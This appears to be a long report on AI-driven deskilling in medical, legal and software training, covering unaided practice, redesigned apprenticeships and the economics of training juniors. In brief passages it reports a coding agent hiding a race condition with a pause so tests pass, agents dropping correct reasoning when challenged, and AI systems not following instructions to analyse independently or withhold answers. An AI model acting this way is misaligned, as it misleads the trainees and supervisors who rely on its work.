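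The benefit of starting alone may depend on having enough time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to imagine they were city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to settle a water pollution case. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents and write an essay justifying their decision. Afterwards, they tried to recall the main idea of each document.

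| When AI was available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled (of 7), 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.8 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Last third of the time | 1.9 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Never | 2.8 | 5.8 | 3.0 |

People in a hurry wrote better essays if they had AI from the start, but people with 30 minutes wrote worse ones. This reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, although no two groups' 30-minute essays differed by a statistically significant amount. For recall, the only significant difference was between people who had AI throughout and people who never had it.

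The people who had AI for the first ten minutes and then worked alone for 20 did no better than those who had it throughout. Those who worked alone for 20 minutes and then got AI scored higher, despite having just as much time without it. If this difference is real, it matters whether the time without AI comes before or after people see the AI's output. A resident who reads the AI's report, closes it and then studies the scan may get little of the benefit of answering first.

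Answering first may also not improve the decision at hand, even if it helps people learn. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American doctors worked through written cases with a specially designed AI system. Doctors who could use the AI from the start scored 85%, and those who answered first and then revised scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. With ordinary reference sources alone, doctors scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who had the AI from the start scored about nine points higher than those who answered first. But the trial didn't test the doctors without AI afterwards, so it can't show which group learned more.

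Everett and colleagues told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't always do so. An AI that repeats a trainee's mistake can't correct it, so the safest arrangement is for the AI to finish its own reading before it receives the trainee's.

*Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (2026) notes that the hard part of fading help is deciding when to withdraw it. In *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a programming tutor that adjusts its help during a task. It first asks the learner to make a decision, such as whether a surcharge applies before or after a discount. If the learner stays stuck, it gives a hint, then a contrasting example and finally the answer. Once the learner uses the help, the tutor goes back to asking.

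Hou and colleagues had 131 adults try this tutor and two others. It frustrated them less than a tutor that only asked questions. It also gave away the full answer in one session in 16, compared with one in six for the questions-only tutor, which was never supposed to give answers. The study measured effort, frustration and what learners delegated, but not what they could later do alone.

None of these experiments tested skill months later or followed trainees in medicine, law or programming through a course of AI-off practice. The Minnesota trial with law students lasted only three hours. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*, the unaided test came one day after training. The case that AI-off practice will produce better checkers in five years' time therefore rests on general research about learning and on the experience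 of pilots.

### How much practice is enough?

In the 1971 experiment, four months without flying was enough to weaken pilots' thinking skills. According to Casner and colleagues, US rules allow pilots to fly by sight, without passengers, after almost two years of inactivity, but by instruments after no more than six months. Some skills last longer. They also cite a 2011 study by Boet and colleagues in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia*, which found that complex procedural skills lasted at least a year after one simulator session.

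Research on how to spread practice over time suggests that frequent sessions work better than an annual refresher. In *Spacing Effects in Learning* (2008), Cepeda and colleagues taught more than 1,350 people facts, had them review the facts after a gap of up to three and a half months, and tested them up to a year after the review. For a test a year away, the best gap was about 5% to 10% of that time, or roughly three to five weeks. Reading scans is a different skill from remembering facts, so the study supports practising monthly rather than yearly but doesn't establish an exact interval.

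Someone who works with AI still sees cases every day, so their skills may fade more slowly than those of a pilot who stops flying. But the Polish colonoscopists' unaided detection rate fell within three months of AI's arrival, even though they still worked without it on some days. If AI caused the fall, a few AI-free days are not always enough to maintain skill.

The FAA's reluctance to set quotas makes sense for hospitals too. A department could start with one session a month, test its staff without AI every few months and add sessions if the scores fall. Detecting a decline in one person would take a lot of cases. For an 80% chance of noticing that a radiologist's accuracy had dropped from 85% to 75%, each test would need roughly:

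scans per test ≈ 16 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 256

Here 0.8 is the average of the two accuracies. Few departments could spare the time to test every radiologist on that many scans, but a department could pool the results of ten radiologists who read 26 each. This would reveal a general decline, but not which radiologists needed more practice.

These figures apply to maintaining a skill. Trainees are still building theirs, so they need far more unaided practice, and learning curves are a better guide to how much. For example, if most of the improvement in reading prostate scans comes within the first 75 cases, a programme might keep the AI off for at least that many.

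### When the AI would have helped the patient

*Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) proposes that hospitals schedule practice sessions without digital aids, in which trainees accept some inefficiency and risk. But if the cases are real, patients bear most of that risk. Going by the trials Altal and colleagues pooled, a trainee who did 30 colonoscopies without CADe would leave about two more patients with an undetected adenoma. The harm might be small, since CADe made no measurable difference to the detection of the most worrying adenomas. It could be much greater if trainees practised without software that detects collapsed lungs.

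One solution is to run the AI but hide its reading of an X-ray until the resident has committed to a report. A senior then settles any disagreement before the report reaches the doctor treating the patient. The patient benefits from both readings, and the resident gets quick feedback. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* examined AI in a similar role with 22 qualified mammogram readers, though it studied screening rather than training.

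Residents who know that the AI will check their work may look less carefully, as readers did in the mammography experiment when they expected AI support. A hospital could watch for this by scoring their first readings separately. The delay also has to be safe. In a colonoscopy, a warning is of little use once the scope is out, so a supervisor could watch the AI's markers on a second screen and speak up when the trainee misses a polyp. For emergencies where minutes matter, practice without AI may be better done on a simulator.

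Patients in teaching hospitals already accept some disadvantages so that doctors can learn, such as a longer operation when the surgeon lets a resident take over. Withholding AI is easier to justify on the same grounds if someone else checks the result, or if it is uncertain whether the AI helps patients. It is hard to justify if the AI clearly prevents serious harm and nothing replaces it.

### Getting people to work without AI

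Even experienced professionals may resist practising without AI. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found this while trying to measure how much AI speeds up programming (METR, 2026). From August 2025, it paid 57 open-source developers $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. When surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Another finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

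Developers in METR's earlier study earned $150 an hour, so the lower pay may explain some of the reluctance. But METR thinks the main reason was that developers now expected AI to help them more. They had a median of ten years' experience and could presumably have done much of the work alone. A trainee who has never done it alone may be even less willing to try.

People who choose their own AI-off tasks will probably choose those where AI helps least. One of METR's developers avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. A developer's skills may be fading fastest on tasks like these, so a supervisor should choose the tasks, or they should be drawn at random. Someone also has to enforce the ban on AI, since many people in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies used AI after being told not to. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which half of 885 students switched off an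 AI tutor's guardrails when they had the option.

A gentler approach is to make the AI less convenient. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for help less often when each request cost them more. A department could require residents to write a sentence of their own reasoning before each request, which would take a little effort and make them think first.

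METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, to get more people to follow the rules. An employer could similarly ask staff to give up AI for one week a year. Staff might accept that more readily than a monthly session, but they would then go most of the year without practice, longer than the 1971 pilots went before their thinking skills declined.

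## How could apprenticeships be redesigned?

Practice without AI will fill only part of a trainee's week. The rest of the time, residents, junior lawyers and developers will have AI available, and how much they learn will depend largely on which tasks they get and what their seniors ask them about the work. People in all three professions have suggested new ways to assign tasks and question trainees, but nearly all of these are still proposals. The programme with the best measured results, at the University of New Hampshire's law school, predates generative AI.

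### Medical training in three phases

Ke and colleagues' three-phase plan keeps AI out of trainees' reasoning until they can manage without it. Quinn adapts the plan for dentistry and adds a form of assessment for each phase.

In the first phase, a dental student reads X-rays and plans treatment with the AI disabled, then explains the reasoning in an oral exam. The student can use AI to revise but not to make the diagnosis. In the second phase, the student corrects errors in AI-written treatment plans and compares their own performance with and without AI. In the third, the student treats patients under supervision with AI's help. Supervisors assess what the student contributes beyond the AI's output, such as findings from the examination or an understanding of what the patient wants. Students must show competence in each phase before starting the next, and they still take some tests without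 AI in the third.

Quinn suggests that students use AI at home to draft diagnoses and treatment plans, then spend class time criticising the drafts with a teacher. For example, a student might bring an AI-written plan for Thursday's patient to Tuesday's class. It would be sensible for the student to write their own plan first. The teacher doesn't need to know more about AI than the students, but does need to recognise a convincing mistake. Quinn thinks many teachers will need training in this.

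The plan is based mainly on general research about learning. Große and Renkl found that weaker students learned more from correct solutions, which gives some support to the order of the phases but doesn't show how long the first phase should last.

Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, object to moving a whole year group through fixed phases, because a trainee may be ready to use AI for one task but not for another. They propose sorting each task into one of four groups. In the first, only a human expert should help. In the second, AI can support a learner who still does the reasoning, and in the third, it can work alongside one who is already competent. In the fourth, AI does the whole task because the learner can't do it yet.

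This is more flexible, but it relies on learners to judge their own ability. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students in which at least 95% overestimated how well they had taken a virtual patient's history or examined the patient, so a senior would have to help with the sorting. The last group also needs a senior, because a learner who can't do a task may be unable to check the AI's version of it.

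A programme could combine the two ideas by running the phases separately for each skill. A second-year radiology resident might use AI for chest X-rays but still read brain scans without it.

### Questioning a resident about one case

In a survey cited by Tsim and colleagues, 85.5% of trainee doctors already used AI for purposes such as clinical decisions and research, but 97.1% had received no formal teaching about it. In *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, a 2025 review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin propose that senior doctors treat each use of AI as an occasion for teaching. Their method, DEFT-AI, has four steps: diagnosis, evidence, feedback and teaching.

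Suppose a resident admits a woman who is short of breath and has swollen legs. The resident asks a language model for the likeliest cause, gets the answer "heart failure" and proposes treating her for it. The senior could respond as follows:

1. Diagnosis: The senior asks the resident to think aloud about the case, then to say which AI tool they used, what they typed and whether they had a diagnosis in mind beforehand. It turns out that the resident typed "swollen legs" but didn't mention that the left calf was much more swollen than the right.
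2. Evidence: The senior asks what supports heart failure, what counts against it and how the resident checked the AI's answer. The uneven swelling suggests a blood clot in the leg, part of which may have travelled to the lungs. The senior might also ask the resident to present the case again without referring to the AI.
3. Feedback: The resident says what they missed before the senior adds anything. Here, they missed the significance of the calf and asked the AI before listing possible causes themselves.
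4. Teaching: The senior explains how to assess the risk of a clot. They then give the AI the full findings and see whether its answer changes.

*The arc of uncertainty across clinicians’ interactions with AI* suggests similar questions for supervisors to ask, including what the trainee might have left out of the prompt and why the trainee consulted AI at all. The first question would have quickly exposed the problem in this case.

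DEFT-AI has started to reach teaching hospitals. AAAAI (2026), the American professional society for allergy specialists, recommends using it to teach fellows, who are doctors training in a subspecialty. Abdulnour told ReachMD (2026) that on his intensive care rounds in Boston, he opens a language model on his phone whenever the team discusses a patient, partly to show residents where it can help with their blind spots. If the residents give their own assessment before he opens it, they also practice reasoning alone. These are signs that teachers like the method, but it would take a trial to show whether residents taught this way catch more errors.

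### Committing to an answer, then comparing

"No Struggle, No Mastery", a May 2026 JAMA Viewpoint by Ron Keren, Bimal Desai and Dan West, makes four proposals. All three men help run the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Desai explained the proposals in an interview with Joseph in *Designing for Health*.

The simplest redesign, "commit then compare", is to have trainees give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Desai would apply this to ordinary hospital software too. When a resident treats a child with pneumonia, the ordering system can recommend the standard antibiotic. He suggests that the system first prompt the resident to name the two bacteria that worry them most and the antibiotic they would choose. The child still gets the recommended drug, and the resident has had to think about why it is the right one. The AAMC, the association of American medical schools, reports similar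 guidance for students, who are also asked to reflect on whether the AI helped.

In the second proposal, AI checks the doctor, reversing the usual roles. Desai's example is a patient with a low calcium level. A specialist asked for a repeat test last week, nobody did it, and the AI offers to order it. He thinks such a system could be ready in about five years. Trainees would still do the work themselves and the AI would catch some of their omissions, but the system wouldn't teach them to notice when the AI misses something.

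The third proposal is to forbid AI in some areas of work. The fourth, "precision education", uses hospital records to find gaps in a trainee's experience. If a resident is halfway through a month in the emergency department and has never treated diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, the system prompts them to look out for it. Joseph suggests going further and assigning the next likely case to that resident.

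Desai says there isn't yet evidence that these are the best methods. Kumar and colleagues' experiment offers some support for committing to an answer first, but it used mathematics problems, not medical ones. For precision education, two trainees at the Philadelphia hospital showed that its electronic records could reveal which kinds of cases each trainee was seeing. A hospital could therefore find gaps in a trainee's experience, but their work didn't show that using the records to fill those gaps produces better doctors.

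### Three sign-offs instead of one

At present, a supervisor who signs off a resident as competent to read chest X-rays may not distinguish between what the resident can do alone and what they can do with AI. Quinn's assessments imply three separate judgments:

| Sign-off | What the resident does | Who might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided reasoning | Reads new scans without AI and explains each reading | A resident with false proficiency |
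| Reasoning with AI | Reads scans with AI and justifies accepting or overriding it | A resident who gives up correct answers, or ignores good advice |
| Appraisal of AI output | Looks for errors in a mixture of correct and incorrect AI reports | A resident who reads well but approves whatever looks plausible |

There is some evidence that a sign-off for working without AI can't replace one for working with it. The inexperienced readers in the aneurysm study matched the experts until the AI misled them, so they could have passed the unaided test and failed the one with AI.

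It is unclear whether any examining or licensing body has adopted all three. Quinn reports that dentistry's competency frameworks don't yet clearly specify how students should show they can work without AI, or which skills they can safely delegate to it. BMJ Group's *Overreliance on AI risks eroding new and future doctors’ critical thinking* describes an editorial that found few institutional policies and little regulatory guidance on generative AI in medicine.

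The proposals closest to adoption would fit AI into existing assessments. *Advancing AI Competency in Graduate Medical Education* (Mahmud, Jadotte and Lane) proposes linking AI skills to the Milestones, the scale American residency programmes already use to rate trainees. Raka and colleagues propose treating the review of AI-written notes as a clinical skill, with its own exercises and scores.

Separate sign-offs would also take time. A radiology programme that assessed 20 skills in all three ways would need 60 assessments for each resident. It might have to use all three only for the skills where a missed error does the most harm.

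### Checklists, clients and residencies for lawyers

In law, the simplest proposal is to make juniors show how they checked the AI's work. *The missing skill in legal AI training* (Runyon, 2026) describes a checklist suggested by Lucie Allen, who jointly runs the legal training company Barbri. A junior who uses AI to research a point of law would confirm that each source exists, check it and make sure they could explain it without help. They would then hand in the work with a "judgment memo" that says where they used AI, what they questioned and how they found any errors.

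A checklist that starts from the AI's sources should catch invented cases, but it can't reveal a source that the AI left out. *Honing legal judgment* (Runyon, 2026) describes a drill that could help. Kevin Lee, a former law professor, would have juniors attack an AI draft by looking for missing authorities, weak inferences and law from the wrong jurisdiction. He would also keep some slow research, such as following citations from one case to the next, because of what it teaches.

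A junior could also ask AI to write the judgment memo, so a partner would have to question the junior in person to find out whether the judgment was the junior's own. Allen wants firms to train senior lawyers to do this questioning.

Some firms expect juniors to learn more from complicated matters as routine work disappears. Simmons & Simmons' *Legal talent 2.0* (2026), a law firm's view of its own profession, suggests that juniors take part in complex work while experienced lawyers explain what they decided and why. This could include earlier contact with clients. Before a call about a disputed delivery, for example, a junior might write down the advice they would give, then listen to the partner's advice and ask about the differences afterwards. This is "commit then compare" with a partner in place of the AI, and it helps protect the junior from having to advise clients before they can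 assess the risks.

A more ambitious idea is to make supervised practice after law school compulsory. *Honing legal judgment*, a white paper from the Thomson Reuters Institute, proposes this as part of licensing, on the model of medical residency. Graduates would work for clients under supervision before they could practise independently.

A residency would guarantee trainees a post but not practice, as the surgical residents Beane studied found. A residency for lawyers would therefore need rules about what work residents do themselves, as well as how long they serve.

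Two American law schools already include a lot of supervised work. Northeastern's students spend almost a year in four full-time placements before they graduate. New Hampshire's Daniel Webster programme goes further by replacing the usual bar exam with an assessment of students' practical work. Its students did well in simulated client interviews, which is encouraging for practical training in general but provides little evidence about checking AI. The programme also shows that an American state can license lawyers based on supervised work, which would make it easier to add separate sign-offs for work with and without AI.

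Examiners would first have to agree on what to test. The legal writer Jordan Furlong told Runyon that the profession has no consensus on what legal judgment is. The white paper proposes dividing it into smaller skills, such as recognising when two similar-looking cases are legally different, or deciding how much effort a matter deserves.

### Preceptors for software developers

*Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI* (Russinovich and Hanselman, 2026) proposes that software companies keep hiring juniors even though the juniors will slow their teams down at first. Each junior would work with a *preceptor*, an experienced engineer whose job includes teaching them. A preceptor would have three to five juniors, and the programme would last at least a year. Hanselman got the idea from his wife, who trained under a preceptor as a student nurse, according to LeadDev's *A model for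 growing the next generation of developers* (2026).

In an ordinary week, a junior and a preceptor would give coding agents a series of small tasks on a real product, then examine the results closely together. When the junior worked alone, the coding assistant would ask questions before writing any code. The preceptor would read the chat logs to find out what the junior had misunderstood.

Russinovich and Hanselman, who both work at Microsoft, give an example of the errors they mean. A program was crashing because of a *race condition*, a fault that appears only when simultaneous operations happen in an unlucky order. An agent's fix was to insert a short pause, which hid the fault without removing it. A junior might have accepted the change once the tests passed. When an engineer challenged the agent, it agreed that its reasoning was wrong. But agents sometimes also abandon correct reasoning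 when challenged, so a junior can't rely on the agent's answer to tell whether a fix is sound.

A preceptor could instead ask the junior to explain which operations conflict and how to make the crash happen every time. In another of Russinovich and Hanselman's examples, an engineer had the agent add pauses to expose a race condition. A junior who can trigger the crash reliably can also test whether a fix works.

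Having juniors defend code this way should expose gaps in their understanding, as Balepur and colleagues' questions did for students who had used an agent. But that experiment also points to a weakness in the proposal. Those students understood their own games less well because they had directed an agent instead of writing the code themselves, and LeadDev describes juniors working the same way.

Juniors could therefore become reviewers before they have the experience they need to review well. Nguyen has the same concern about medical trainees. Russinovich and Hanselman do want juniors to get direct experience of debugging and implementation. To ensure this, a preceptor could have them write certain parts of the product themselves for the first few months before moving them on to reviewing what agents write.

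Coding tools could also do some teaching during ordinary work. After repairing a crash, an agent might show the junior two possible fixes and ask which would still work with 1,000 users at once. The question would have to be easy to postpone, because juniors with a deadline may turn off a tool that keeps interrupting them. They may also take their questions from the tool to another chatbot if they know a preceptor reads its logs.

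Preceptorship for developers is still a proposal. When LeadDev interviewed Russinovich and Hanselman in March 2026, they were only considering a paper on how to implement it. Some people in the industry doubt that juniors need rescuing. Willison (2026) quotes a summary of a Thoughtworks retreat whose participants concluded that juniors are more profitable than ever, because AI gets them through their unproductive early months faster. The participants were more worried about mid-level engineers who had never learned the fundamentals. But a junior can be profitable without learning much, so profitability is a reason to hire juniors rather than evidence that their training works.

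### Giving juniors the work that would teach them

Companies that use AI agents will increasingly need software to decide which tasks go to an agent and which to a person. If the software assigns tasks based only on speed and cost, it will give the routine work to AI. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes also taking into account what a task would teach. The system would track each junior's skills and send them tasks slightly beyond what they can already do. AI would help at first, for example by supplying a template, and would gradually help less as the junior improved.

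Suppose the system estimates that a junior developer has a 95% chance of fixing one bug alone, a 60% chance of fixing a second and a 5% chance of fixing a third. It might give the second bug to the junior, with an outline of where to look, and give the other two to AI. After the junior had fixed a few similar bugs, the system would stop providing outlines.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose this but don't test it. A trial should look for two problems. If the system judges skill from work done with AI, it will overestimate juniors who do well only with AI's help and send them tasks they can't manage, so it needs regular results from unaided work. It could also remove too many easy tasks. A resident who can clear a normal chest X-ray 95% of the time still needs to see many more of them to learn the full range of what is normal. A radiology department would have to reserve a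 share of ordinary scans for residents, regardless of the system's estimate of what they had left to learn.

Hospitals may be able to try this first, since the Philadelphia records already show which cases trainees have missed. A hospital could randomise residents to receive cases as usual or cases chosen based on those gaps, then compare how well they perform unaided at the end of the year.

### Finding time to teach

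Most of these proposals need more of seniors' time. Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a set of slides for hospital teachers, covers methods of this kind and presents its questions as free and needing no help from the IT department, but asking them takes time. If a senior has four residents with eight patients each and spends ten minutes questioning them about every patient, that takes more than five hours a day. Discussing one case per resident takes 40 minutes in total. The senior should choose that case, because residents may prefer to discuss the ones they understand.

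Preceptorship is more demanding. Russinovich and Hanselman say that software teams commonly have around ten juniors for each lead engineer, so a company with 30 juniors might have three leads. At three to five juniors per preceptor, it would need six to ten preceptors. If each junior took up four hours of a preceptor's week, a preceptor with five juniors would spend half the week teaching. AI has also increased these engineers' output the most, so each hour they spend teaching now costs the company more.

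AI can take over some of the administration of training. *Postgraduate General Practice Training Under Early Clinical Responsibility*, a review of training for family doctors, says AI can monitor trainees' mix of cases and identify what they need to learn. But the review also says AI can't replace supervisors, who have to judge each situation and are legally accountable.

Slightly more senior trainees, or near-peers, could do some of the teaching instead. A systematic review cited in a KevinMD article (2026) found that near-peer teaching produced results about as good as faculty teaching. For example, a third-year resident could take a first-year through DEFT-AI. This may work less well once the third-years have also trained with AI, since they could share the first-years' blind spots. A hospital could require them to pass the unaided and appraisal sign-offs before they teach.

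Even seniors who have time may prefer to spend it on their own work. Allen says some partners and senior associates already bypass juniors because AI produces polished drafts faster. A firm could discourage this by recording how many contracts each junior drafts before seeing an AI version and counting that number in partners' performance reviews. Hanselman and Russinovich point to hospitals, which accept the cost of preceptors partly because experienced nurses are expensive to replace. That reason for funding training is weaker for a software company whose newly trained juniors can leave for a competitor.

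"Commit then compare" is probably the easiest proposal to keep up on a busy day, because a resident can write down a diagnosis in less than a minute without a senior in the room. When the resident's answer differs from the AI's, someone still needs to explain the difference, but a senior can do that for a handful of cases at the end of the shift.

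## Who will pay to train juniors whose routine work has lost its value?

The economist Luis Garicano writes in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* that a law firm can bill a client $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. This covers the associate's salary while they learn. The associate accepts lower pay at first in exchange for skills. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) compares apprentices' forgone pay to tuition.

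Harker (2026), a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, takes a lower view of juniors' work in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along*. He points out that partners often had to redo an associate's document, and that senior doctors often had to retake the patient history a resident took at 2 a.m. He thinks employers accepted this because they wanted future seniors, and the juniors' output helped offset the cost. On either account, training costs the employer more if AI makes that output worth less.

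### Skills that workers can take elsewhere

In 1964, the economist Gary Becker distinguished between skills useful only to the current employer, such as knowing its billing system, and general skills, such as spotting a risky clause. Employers hesitate to pay for general training because a rival may hire the trained worker away by offering more money. Workers can pay for it themselves, though, by accepting lower wages while they learn.

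Employers do pay for some general training. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) cites research that explains this by imperfections in the job market. For example, rivals may not know how good a worker is, or there may be few other employers nearby. The worker then stays for less pay than their work is worth, so the employer earns back part of what it spent on training.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a junior costs a firm 300 in pay and supervision over three years and produces routine work worth 270, so training has a net cost of 30. Allowing for those who leave, the firm expects to gain an average of 35 from each expert it trains, so it trains them. Then AI cuts the value of the routine work to 180. The net cost rises to 120, and the firm stops training. But each expert would have been worth 150 to employers as a group, which is more than the 120 that training would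 have cost.

In this example, the firm stops training juniors once their routine work is worth less than 265, only 2% below its old value. Employers as a group would gain from training as long as that work was worth at least 150. Between those two values, training is worthwhile for employers as a group, but no firm will pay for it alone.

The junior could make up the missing 85 by taking a pay cut. If 240 of the firm's 300 is pay, the junior would earn about 35% less for three years, which many graduates could not afford and minimum-wage law might forbid.

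### Apprentices who can pay only with work

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models one master and one apprentice. The apprentice has no money to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later, so the master stretches out the training to get as much work as possible before the apprentice leaves.

In Garicano and Rayo's model, AI has two opposing effects on training. It does the simplest work almost for free, so apprentices must know more before they are useful. It also makes advanced apprentices and experts more productive, so there is more worth learning. If a fully trained person produces more than e (about 2.72) times as much as a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

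A simplified version of their earlier apprenticeship model shows where e comes from. Let x be what the apprentice can produce at the start, as a share of a trained expert's output. A higher x makes each month of the apprentice's work more valuable but leaves less to teach, so the apprentice leaves sooner. The master's profit is proportional to:

x × ln(1/x)

The master's profit is largest when x is 1/e, or about 37%. If AI can do only what someone at 30% can, the master still starts the apprentice at 37% and loses nothing. If AI reaches 50%, the apprentice has to start there, and the master's profit falls by 6%. At 80%, it falls by about half. These figures assume that AI doesn't change the expert's output, and profits would be higher if AI raised it. So a ratio below e removes the guarantee, but it doesn't mean training has become unprofitable.

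Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains that a company could estimate its own ratio by comparing what a highly trained person produces using AI with what AI produces alone. The comparison is easier to make for contract review than for client advice.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) also assumes that juniors can pay for training only with their work. They have no savings, and lenders won't accept future expertise as security because nobody can repossess it. Juniors' wages can't fall below zero, so the best experts have more applicants than places. Ide interprets the very low wages in the model as long hours for modest pay, as in medical residencies and junior jobs at law firms.

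In Ide's model, automation leads each of the best experts to take on fewer juniors. The other juniors go to weaker experts, learn less and later become weaker teachers. Output rises at first, but growth can slow afterwards even if every junior still has a job. The opposite can happen if AI saves experts enough supervision time to run more projects and take on more juniors. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the first case better, but the evidence that juniors are moving to less prestigious firms is so far anecdotal. In the basic model, juniors end up exactly as skilled as the expert they work for, which probably exaggerates how much the choice of mentor matters.

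### A shared pool of experts

Lovett's paper, which contains no mathematical model, compares a profession's experts to a common pasture that each farmer has a reason to overgraze. A firm that stops hiring juniors keeps all the savings, but it shares the harm of having fewer experts later with every other employer in the profession. Employers used to produce new experts without meaning to, because they needed juniors to get the work done.

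A firm that hires an experienced person today benefits from training that other firms provided five to 20 years ago. Lovett therefore predicts that if firms began cutting junior posts in 2023, a shortage of experts would appear between 2030 and 2045. He says that the pool of experts remains healthy in most professions. He also cites Elinor Ostrom's finding that communities often manage shared resources well once they agree on rules and monitor one another.

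*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) simulates a single firm from late 2022 to about 2050. In the model, juniors use AI to do the work it covers well, seniors do the rest, and only practice without AI builds skill. Catrinescu then makes one change, giving juniors a fifth of the work that AI doesn't cover well, which they do without AI.

| Model output | Usual division of work | A fifth of uncovered work to juniors |
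|---|---|---|
| Juniors' average skill in 2035 (senior = 1) | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Years of unaided practice for an average junior to become a senior, in 2035 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| Share of the firm's work lost in 2035 | 1.5% | 4.1% |
| Share of the firm's work lost in 2050 | 9.1% | 4.7% |

The firm loses about 4% of its output a year when juniors take on this harder work, because they do some of it badly. Under the usual division of work, it loses nothing until 2032, when it starts to run short of seniors. If that loss grows steadily after 2035, it passes 4% in about 2040. A manager whose bonus depends on the next three years has little reason to accept the earlier loss. Even with the change, juniors in 2035 would be much less skilled than those of 2022, whose skill averages 0.73 in the model.

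These figures all come from a model, and Catrinescu had to assume many of its inputs, including how skilled juniors are when they start and how much work AI covered in 2022. The model also can't represent a junior who tries a task alone while the firm delivers the AI's version. Catrinescu acknowledges that this arrangement could avoid some of the 4% loss. It resembles "commit then compare", so that method may be a cheaper way to train juniors than letting them deliver poor work.

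### Could the market fix the problem?

AI might make training faster. If the junior in the invented example needed one year instead of three, at the same yearly cost and output, the net cost would fall from 120 to 40. The firm would then be 5 short of breaking even, and a small pay cut could cover that. But the experiments on learning with AI have had mixed results, and they measured learning over hours or months, not whether someone became an expert sooner. Faster training can also hurt a firm that profits from its juniors' work, since they can leave sooner.

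Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, model what firms do when AI raises productivity or speeds up learning. When productivity rises, firms in the model temporarily freeze junior hiring, then return to their old ratio of juniors to seniors, sometimes after swinging back and forth. When people learn faster, the ratio falls permanently. A drop in junior hiring could therefore be temporary, or could mean that firms need fewer trainees to produce each senior. Rost and Stephany note that AI's share of the recent drop is still disputed.

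AI could also create new work for juniors to learn from. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which managers use AI to develop new products, which gives juniors new tasks, but firms also use it to automate existing tasks. If people can learn a lot on the job, this economy can settle into either of two states, and the model doesn't predict which. In one, cheaper AI leads to more new tasks, more learning and more skilled managers. In the other, it leads to more automation and less learning, possibly until juniors learn nothing.

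A shortage of experts might raise their pay, which should encourage people to train. Catrinescu's simulation leaves this out because it holds wages fixed. But higher pay motivates trainees more than it does employers. Suppose a shortage raises an expert's later earnings by 100. A firm that trained the expert has to match rivals' offers, so it may gain no more than the 35 it expected before. The trainee now has a good reason to accept a pay cut of 85, but still has to live on what is left. Loans could help if lenders were willing to take the risk.

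Experts' pay may not rise. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Expertise*, argue that automation's effect on the value of the remaining work depends on whether that work requires more or less expertise. A lawyer who no longer has to proofread may spend more time on difficult advice, which only a limited number of people can give. If AI gives the advice and leaves the lawyer to enter it into forms, many more people could do the job. Even if pay rises, the increase may come too late to prevent a shortage, because experts take years to train.

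Some employers may train their own experts anyway. Catrinescu cites a report that IBM planned to triple its entry-level hiring in the US in 2026, partly to make sure it has senior staff in the future. IBM also shifted these jobs from coding towards work with customers, so its new hires may not learn to check code.

### Who could cover the difference?

Governments could help pay to train juniors, as the US government does for doctors. Medicare, its health insurance for older and disabled people, pays teaching hospitals towards the cost of training residents, so hospitals don't depend entirely on the value of residents' work. Other professions could have a similar scheme, but it would be vulnerable to budget cuts. Since 1997, Congress has limited the number of residents Medicare supports. Subsidies also go to some firms that would have trained people anyway. According to Silicon Continent,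 Singapore refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training. Afrouzi and colleagues would tax the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidise the creation of new ones. They warn that a general tax on AI could backfire by discouraging new tasks as well as automation.

A government or profession could charge every employer a levy and pay the money to those that train. In the invented example, employers together would gain 150 from training that costs 120, so they could all benefit if the firm that trains received at least 85. A levy addresses poaching because a firm that hires other firms' trainees still contributes. Britain introduced an apprenticeship levy in 2017, set at 0.5% of an employer's pay bill above £3 million. Deciding what counts as training is difficult. If employers can claim the money for any approved course, they may buy courses instead of giving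 juniors supervised cases. Garicano also suggests that competitors could form training consortia voluntarily, though each firm would still be tempted to stay out and hire the people the others trained.

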